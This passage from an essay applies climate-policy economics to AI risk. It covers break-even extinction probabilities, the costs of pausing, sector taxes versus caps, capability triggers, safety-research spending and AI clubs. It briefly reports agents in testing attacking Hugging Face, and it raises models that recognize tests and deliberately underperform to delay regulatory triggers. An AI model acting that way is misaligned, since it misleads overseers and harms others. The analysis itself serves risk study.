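| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| *Highest risk worth accepting at launch* | *69%* | *19%* | *3%* | *1%* |

People do not need to wait long if safety research is fast, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile unless the starting risk is very high. Most of the delays are short, but the bottom row shows that short delays can leave a lot of danger. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%.

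The model probably overstates the harm from a short delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years. With the actual death rate, the formula gives a best delay of 20 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best delay in this example is between 9 and 20 years.

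In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can test the system and use it to help them. He assumes that progress is very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slow. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists. In many cases, it is also best to develop the system sooner.

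This advice depends on two assumptions that events in 2026 make doubtful. In the model, a finished system is harmless until launch, but agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. A pause at the last stage also requires a lead over rivals, and Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a developer that rushes to reach that stage could find that it has no time to pause.

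### Delay and permanent prohibition

Bostrom's 97% and Jones's percentages are break-even probabilities for giving up advanced AI forever, so they do not apply to a delay. If superintelligence would end most deaths, then during a one-year delay up to 62 million people would die whom it could have saved, but everyone who survives the year can still benefit. On Bostrom's assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points.

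If AI is delayed, the deaths it would have prevented in those years are irreversible, and so is the loss of the extra income that people would have earned. But the technology still arrives, and later generations reach the same standard of living slightly later. In climate policy, the irreversible cost of acting too early is mostly money, and governments can compensate the people who lose it, but nobody can compensate a patient who died waiting for a treatment.

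Unlike extinction, a prohibition can be reversed, so it would forgo all of the benefits only if governments never repealed it. Proposals do not always distinguish clearly between a permanent ban and one that could later be lifted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom points out that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

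Bostrom worries that a short pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. At each planned launch date, officials might find it easier to wait a little longer. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because new people would replace them as they aged. If a one-year pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss more than doubles, from 0.8% to 1.7% of the life-years at stake.

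He gives many other ways in which a pause could go wrong:

- If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help.
- Development may continue secretly, in less cooperative countries or in military programs that the rules exempt.
- Chips and methods may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends.
- Badly designed rules may add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the danger.
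- Enforcement may require a powerful system of control that makes the world more authoritarian.

Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities, and he says that his analysis does not imply any particular policy. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. This kind of pause is the least likely to become permanent, but it also gains the least time. A government moratorium could last longer but would be more likely to cause the problems above. A strongly enforced international ban would leave the fewest places for development to continue, so it would be the most likely to become permanent.

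### Future generations and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people who are already alive. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause". He fears policymakers will take the conclusions literally, while Bostrom can say they merely follow from an assumption he does not necessarily endorse.

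Counting future generations changes the answer greatly. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another million years, each as valuable as the last. A ten-year delay would then lose at most one hundred-thousandth of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

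People don't have to value the future nearly that highly to prefer a longer delay. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, suppose today's population would give up a tenth of its life expectancy for later generations. Bostrom's formula then allows a delay of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%.

Jones finds an apparent exception. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people also live longer and longer lives mean more people are alive at any time. This result assumes that society must adopt AI now or never. If society can wait and adopt a safer version later, almost all future generations still get the longer lives, and the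 argument for taking the risk today largely disappears.

Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Bostrom's 97% threshold would therefore be the same if superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Many people would reject that bargain even though average life expectancy would not fall. Jones acknowledges that people often regard extinction as worse than an equal individual risk of death, and that this would lower the acceptable risk.

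Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a developer that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban because it would be impossible to get, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence for this, and someone with a terminal illness might answer differently.

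In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's SIEPR, Jones says the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more risk than people in rich ones, because extra income is worth more to them. Bostrom adds that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people do. Restraint also imposes a risk on people who did not agree to it, so a vote on superintelligence would have to present both launching and holding back as dangerous.

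### Benefits from narrower AI

People give up less by holding back AI if they can get its most valuable benefits without building the most dangerous systems. In the talk *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research.

His earlier model shows how much this could matter. Suppose narrow AI halves mortality without any risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, life without superintelligence is then worth 438 instead of 325, while life with it is still worth 458. Superintelligence now adds only faster growth, and the highest risk worth accepting for it falls from 29% to 4.3%. If narrow AI achieves half of that reduction in mortality, the highest acceptable risk is 18%.

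Medical progress would also make waiting less deadly in Bostrom's model. He considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and reach people around the world. Trials and worldwide rollout could slow the benefits of superintelligence too, at least until it found a faster way to test treatments.

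Nobody knows how much of AI's medical benefits narrow systems could provide. Narrow systems already predict protein shapes and help discover drugs, but reversing aging may require much more general research ability. A system that helps design a treatment for a virus may also help someone make the virus worse, so restricting general AI while supporting medical AI would still require safeguards against misuse.

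## Which policy rules carry over from climate economics

A government could restrict general AI while supporting medical AI, but climate economists usually recommend treating all carbon dioxide emissions the same, because a ton does the same harm whoever emits it. Much of their other policy advice also depends on the physics of the gas or on how slowly the climate changes.

### One tax for every use

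A carbon tax equal to marginal damage gives every emitter a reason to cut emissions whenever cutting costs less than the harm. The government only needs to count tons, which it can do from fuel sales, and put a price on the damage. It doesn't need to know who can cut cheaply. Economists disagree widely about that price, and some dispute that it should be uniform. Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal argued in 1994 that one price for all countries is best only if rich countries compensate poor ones.

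Current proposals for AI would tax things that are easy to count. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers taxes on data centers' electricity, carbon emissions from AI, or computing operations. None of these quantities measures danger. A token tax charges as much for a recipe as for part of a cyberattack, and people who run an open-weight model on their own chips buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues mainly want to protect government revenue and living standards from automation, and the volume of use is a more sensible basis for a tax with that purpose.

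Acemoglu and Lensman derive a tax that differs between sectors, to stop firms from adopting the new technology too early. The annual tax is

*µλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q* / (*ρ* − *g*).

As before, *µ* is the probability of a disaster, *λ* its arrival rate and *η* the chance that the sector gets stuck. *Q* is the sector's yearly output with the new technology, which grows at rate *g*, and *ρ* is the discount rate. A disaster does *δQ* of damage each year, of which firms bear *γQ*. The tax therefore equals the expected harm to everyone else.

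A single tax rate would be far too high for some sectors and far too low for others. Suppose a disaster in one sector would do damage worth four times the sector's output, and firms would bear half of it. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers and the slower of their two growth rates, the tax starts at 71% of output, then falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster and to 12% after 40. In a sector where firms would bear all the damage, the tax is zero. At the faster growth rate, the first sector's tax starts at 500% of output, which amounts to a ban.

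A uniform tax also cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. The firms with the least to lose from a disaster still adopt first, and they may be the ones that would harm others most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies, which might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy.

Their alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date and lets the others choose freely. They prove that some such sandbox is better than no regulation if sectors differ only in the damage they would do. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, which is easier than putting a price on the danger in each.

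A tax equal to marginal damage still makes sense for the side effects of AI that people can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how data centers raise electricity bills for nearby households, partly because utilities build capacity for demand that may never arrive. Ohio now requires large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A utility can meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen call the expected harm from an AI catastrophe "inherently speculative". They say AI taxes could also pay for the staff and tests that oversight needs, which requires no estimate of damage.

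### A price or a cap

Instead of taxing emissions, a government can cap them. With perfect information, the two policies give the same result. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which is better when the government must decide before it knows what abatement will cost. A tax fixes the price and leaves the amount of abatement uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. He found that the advantage of a price over a cap is approximately

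*σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²),

where *σ*² is the variance of marginal cost, *C*″ is how steeply marginal cost rises with abatement, and *B*″ is the slope of the marginal benefit. *B*″ is negative because each further unit of abatement is worth less than the one before.

Suppose *σ*² and *C*″ are both 1, and each unit of abatement turns out to cost 1 more than expected. Under a cap, firms abate as much as planned. Under a tax, they abate one unit less, which saves 0.5 more than the benefit the government expected from that unit. But the benefit of each unit rises as abatement falls. If *B*″ is −0.2, the lost benefit is 0.1 larger than expected, so the tax is better by 0.4. If *B*″ is −5, the lost benefit is 2.5 larger than expected, so the cap is better by 2.

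Carbon dioxide resembles the first case because its damage depends on the total accumulated over many decades. On the DICE damage curve at 3°C of warming, another year of emissions raises the damage from the next ton by less than 1%, so it hardly matters if emissions in a given year are higher than planned. *Taxes Versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant* (Karp and Hoel, 1998) extended Weitzman's comparison to pollutants that accumulate. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer) estimated that for greenhouse gases a price produces several times the expected net benefit of a cap.

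Other economists doubt that the slopes settle the question. In *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) consider lasting changes in cost, such as those from new technology. Cheaper abatement lowers emissions in later years, which also reduces the damage from a ton emitted today. Costs and benefits then move together, and they find that this correlation matters as much as the slopes in choosing between a tax and a cap. Weitzman had shown that such a correlation favors a cap, because under a tax firms abate less when abatement is worth more.

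The same correlation is likely for AI. If the next generation of models is more capable than expected, restraint forgoes more benefits but also prevents more danger. In the example where the tax was better by 0.4, a covariance of 0.5 between marginal cost and marginal benefit makes the cap better by 0.1.

A danger threshold is a stronger reason for a limit. Weitzman's example is a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Near that level, a small error matters a lot, so *B*″ is large and negative. If models above a certain level of skill in virology would let amateurs build a dangerous pathogen, a tax that usually kept models below that level would be a poor substitute for a rule that always did.

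But the regulator has to know roughly where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 on a capability scale. Each one-point step up the scale adds the same 10% chance of crossing it, so the expected marginal damage is constant, and a price is better than a limit under Weitzman's formula. The case for a limit is therefore strongest for dangers that a lab can test for, such as help with hacking or virology, and weaker for a loss of control that might begin at almost any level.

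Ease of monitoring also favors limits over prices. Weitzman notes that a price is at a disadvantage if inspectors can check whether a polluter meets a standard but cannot measure its emissions continuously. Similarly, a lab can check whether a model completes a particular cyberattack, but it cannot measure the model's danger in units that could be taxed.

Having many polluters strengthens the case for a price over a cap, because under a price those with low costs do more of the abatement. In the example where the cap was better by 2, its advantage shrinks to 0.3 with three producers whose costs vary independently, and the price is better with more than five. But only a few companies lead AI development, and they use similar chips and methods, so if one company's costs differed from what was expected, the others' probably would too.

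Taxes also work badly when the most eager buyers do the most harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows the average harm from a product but not which users cause it, and who wants the policy with the best worst-case result. That policy is a limit on how much each person can use. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows enough about how harm varies with demand. By Kang's reasoning, a tax works best when the people who want the product most do the least harm, since they keep buying it. Criminals may instead be both eager buyers and the most harmful ones. The Firefox attacks described earlier cost about $1,000 each to build, so a 20% tax would add only about $200.

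Developers also know more about their systems than regulators do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome when a regulator cannot predict what a developer will learn. That policy combines a fixed fee for risky research with a hard limit on how far the research can go, and adds no charge for further research below the limit. The developer is then free to stop if it learns something alarming.

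A tax on each further step can fail badly in their model. As long as no disaster happens, the developer may become just confident enough to find every step worth the tax, even though a regulator with the same information would have stopped. The hard limit prevents this, but because it is set for the worst case, it also stops research that both sides would want to continue when the developer has good reason to be very confident.

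### Does irreversibility favor a price?

Irreversible investment might seem to change the choice between a price and a cap. Under tradable permits, a firm that installs expensive equipment risks finding it unnecessary if the permit price falls, and a fixed tax removes that risk.

Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, tested this with a model in which some firms can reverse their abatement and others cannot. If all abatement is reversible, a tax is better whenever marginal damage rises less steeply than marginal cost, as in Weitzman's analysis. If some of it is irreversible, the slope of marginal damage can be up to

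1 + 0.5*r* / (1 + 2*r*)

times the slope of marginal cost, where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 5%, the limit rises only from 1 to 1.02.

In a longer version of the model, firms that cannot reverse their investment wait to invest until the permit price is two to four times the annual cost of the equipment. They invest less at first but more later, and the differences largely cancel out. Baldursson and von der Fehr conclude that a government choosing between a tax and a cap can ignore irreversibility.

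Their result covers irreversible spending but not irreversible harm, because damage in their model depends only on current emissions. They also find that a cap is best if damage rises without limit above a critical level. For AI, the irreversibility of published weights or of a loss of control could make it much worse to exceed the safe level, which could still favor a limit.

### A schedule or a trigger

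Based on his early models, Nordhaus recommended a "policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts at first and much deeper ones later. A gradual start lets firms replace equipment as it wears out and gives clean technology time to become cheaper. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern called for much stronger early action, largely because he gave more weight to future generations. In 2019, Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner found that the carbon price should start high and then fall as people learn how bad warming will be.

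These economists could all give their advice as a schedule, because being wrong by a year or two changes the climate very little. An error that size may be too large for AI policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The model's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data.

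In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance of a permanent loss of control in that time is 75%. The monthly danger is about 250 times as high at the end as at the start, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A rule that became stricter once a year could be too strict for most of the 18 months and far too lax at the end.

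The alternative to a fixed date is a trigger, a rule that takes effect when models reach a measured level of capability. Suppose a government wants a restriction to start when AI can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours, and current models can manage 25-hour tasks. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 5.5 months, models will reach 100 hours in 11 months, so the government could schedule the restriction for then. But if it doubles every three months, they will reach 100 hours after six months and about 317 hours by the scheduled date.

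A trigger responds to faster progress, but only as accurately as its test measures that progress. An error of a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler found possible in METR's time horizons, would make the trigger about 6.6 months early or late if horizons double every 5.5 months, and 3.6 months if they double every three. Faster progress therefore makes a trigger's timing more accurate and a schedule's less accurate. Models that recognize tests and deliberately do badly could also delay the trigger.

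Triggers must also allow time to act. In Gan's scenario, the danger passes the proposed monthly ceiling after 13.1 months at full speed, and the most dangerous phase begins at 15.1 months. If a government then needed two months to enforce its rule, the restriction would take effect just as that phase began. Governments should therefore set the trigger well below the level at which the danger becomes unacceptable, and write the restriction into law in advance.

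Koh and Sanguanmoo also study limits that change over time. If the regulator learns too, the limit should rise or fall with the regulator's own assessment, not with the developer's optimism. This requires regulators who can judge the evidence themselves. It also matters more who decides that a model has reached a threshold, since developers have reason to interpret unclear results in their own favor.

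### Insurance against extreme losses

Pindyck recommends early abatement as insurance against climate catastrophe, although economists disagree about how much a fat tail strengthens the case. In his example, abatement makes the bad state less damaging but doesn't change its probability. Restraint on AI would instead mostly make a disaster less likely, and one that happened anyway might be just as bad.

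In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called the first kind of spending "self-insurance" and the second "self-protection". Risk aversion always strengthens the case for self-insurance, but it can weaken the case for self-protection. Suppose someone with an income of 100 faces a 50% chance of a disaster that would cut it to 20. The table compares two measures that each cost 10. One adds 24 to income after a disaster, and the other lowers the chance of disaster to 35%. The last column shows the certain income that a person with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 would consider equally good.

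| Measure | Income without disaster | Income after disaster | Average income | Equivalent certain income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 60 | 33 |
| Self-insurance | 90 | 34 | 62 | 49 |
| Self-protection | 90 | 10 | 62 | 24 |

Both measures raise average income by the same amount. But self-protection makes the worst outcome worse, because the person may pay for it and suffer the disaster anyway. A cautious person should therefore buy the self-insurance and refuse the self-protection, although a person who cared only about the average would buy either. For AI, this means fear of a severe but survivable disaster does not automatically justify expensive restraint.

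The objection does not apply to extinction, since nobody would be alive to need the money. Whether to pay to reduce the chance of extinction depends on the break-even probability in the previous section.

The insurance argument applies more directly to measures that limit the damage after something goes wrong. Examples are factories that can quickly make vaccines against a new virus, backups that a cyberattack cannot reach, and hospital staff who can work without AI. These measures help no matter who caused the disaster, and a country can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. They would do little against AI systems that had permanently taken control.

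### Research that lowers the risk

Climate economists broadly agree that governments should pay for clean energy research, because companies cannot capture all the benefits of what they discover. They disagree about how far research can replace a carbon price. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2012 that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, which allow the tax to be lower. The same argument supports public funding for AI safety research, since a method that makes one company's models safer can protect everyone.

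Jones asks how much such research is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In his model, people choose what share *x* of GDP to spend on safety each year before a single moment of danger. The chance of extinction at that moment is

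*δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φe*^(−*αx*)),

where *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and *α* measures how well the spending works. In the main case, the risk is 1%, the danger comes after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of the risk. One full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part.

The life people would still have ahead of them after ten years is worth about 122 years of income today, so removing half a percentage point of risk is worth about 0.61 years of income. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. His calculation counts only people who are already alive.

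The answer depends heavily on how well the spending works. In the table, the middle three rows are Jones's results, and the other two apply his formula.

| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | Best annual spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% of GDP | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| 99% | 6.9% | 0.52% |

If spending a year's GDP on the research would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk, people should spend nothing. If the research works extremely well, a smaller sum is enough.

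Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he gave some weight to future generations, the share of runs at 1% or more rose to 84%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for his assumptions, so they are not probabilities that the spending is justified. For example, he assumed that the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

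Even 1% of US GDP is almost $300 billion a year, and safety research might not be able to absorb that much money quickly. Some of the research could also backfire, because methods that make AI models follow instructions more reliably also make them more useful, which may speed up development. Clean energy research has no close equivalent of this problem.

Gan shows that the same question arises for time spent on safety research as for money. He considers a government that promises to keep the monthly danger below about 5% and to delay AI by no more than a year. Safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17 months in total.

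That fits within the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, the developer can keep both by spending a year entirely on safety and then resuming development. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

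Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Safety tests are a less reliable measure of progress than the falling price of solar panels is for clean energy research. This uncertainty favors increasing the budget in stages and using part of it to find out which methods work. Early spending then has quasi-option value (the value of what it teaches before later decisions) in addition to any risk it removes, but this value is smaller if the danger is only a few years away.

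Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax rate would not need to match the danger each chip poses, but the tax would not cover harm from models that people run on chips they already own.

### Clubs and trade measures

Countries that cut emissions need a way to discourage free riding. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from all other countries. In his model, agreements without penalties achieve very little, while a small tariff can persuade most countries to join. The club works less well when it demands a high carbon price, because staying out then saves more money.

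Pindyck's example shows how large the penalty for staying out must be. A country with a tenth of the world economy gains about 0.7% of GDP from its own early abatement. If abatement costs 2% of GDP, the country saves 1.3% by staying out. A tariff of 7% on exports worth a fifth of its GDP could cost it about that much. If abatement cost 6%, the tariff would have to be about four times as high.

Critics of climate clubs worry that outsiders would retaliate, that the tariffs would break trade rules, and that poor exporters would suffer. The European Union has chosen a narrower measure, a charge on the carbon content of certain imports, such as steel and cement. Nordhaus considered such charges too weak to bring many countries into a club.

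Tariffs would be a weak penalty in a race to superintelligence. In the most competitive case of Roussel and colleagues' model (*C* = 1), a state that races while its rival pauses gains 7% of the value of winning. If winning is worth ten years of GDP, a penalty must cost the state 70% of a year's GDP to cancel that gain. An AI club may also achieve little if it leaves out one capable developer and the danger comes from the first system past a threshold.

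An AI club could withhold advanced chips, which would hurt a leading developer far more than a tariff would. For this to work as a club, countries must be able to get the chips by accepting the safety rules. Current American export controls aim to preserve a lead over China and do not offer that bargain. A country that expects to lose access whatever it does has no reason to restrain its AI development and more reason to build its own chip industry.

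Clubs are better suited to rules for commercial AI services. Member countries could require safety tests and incident reports from any company that sells AI to their citizens, wherever it is based. A company that wants those customers would have to comply wherever it trains the models it sells. The threat of losing customers in member countries would have little effect on military programs, which do not need them, or on developers who give their models away.
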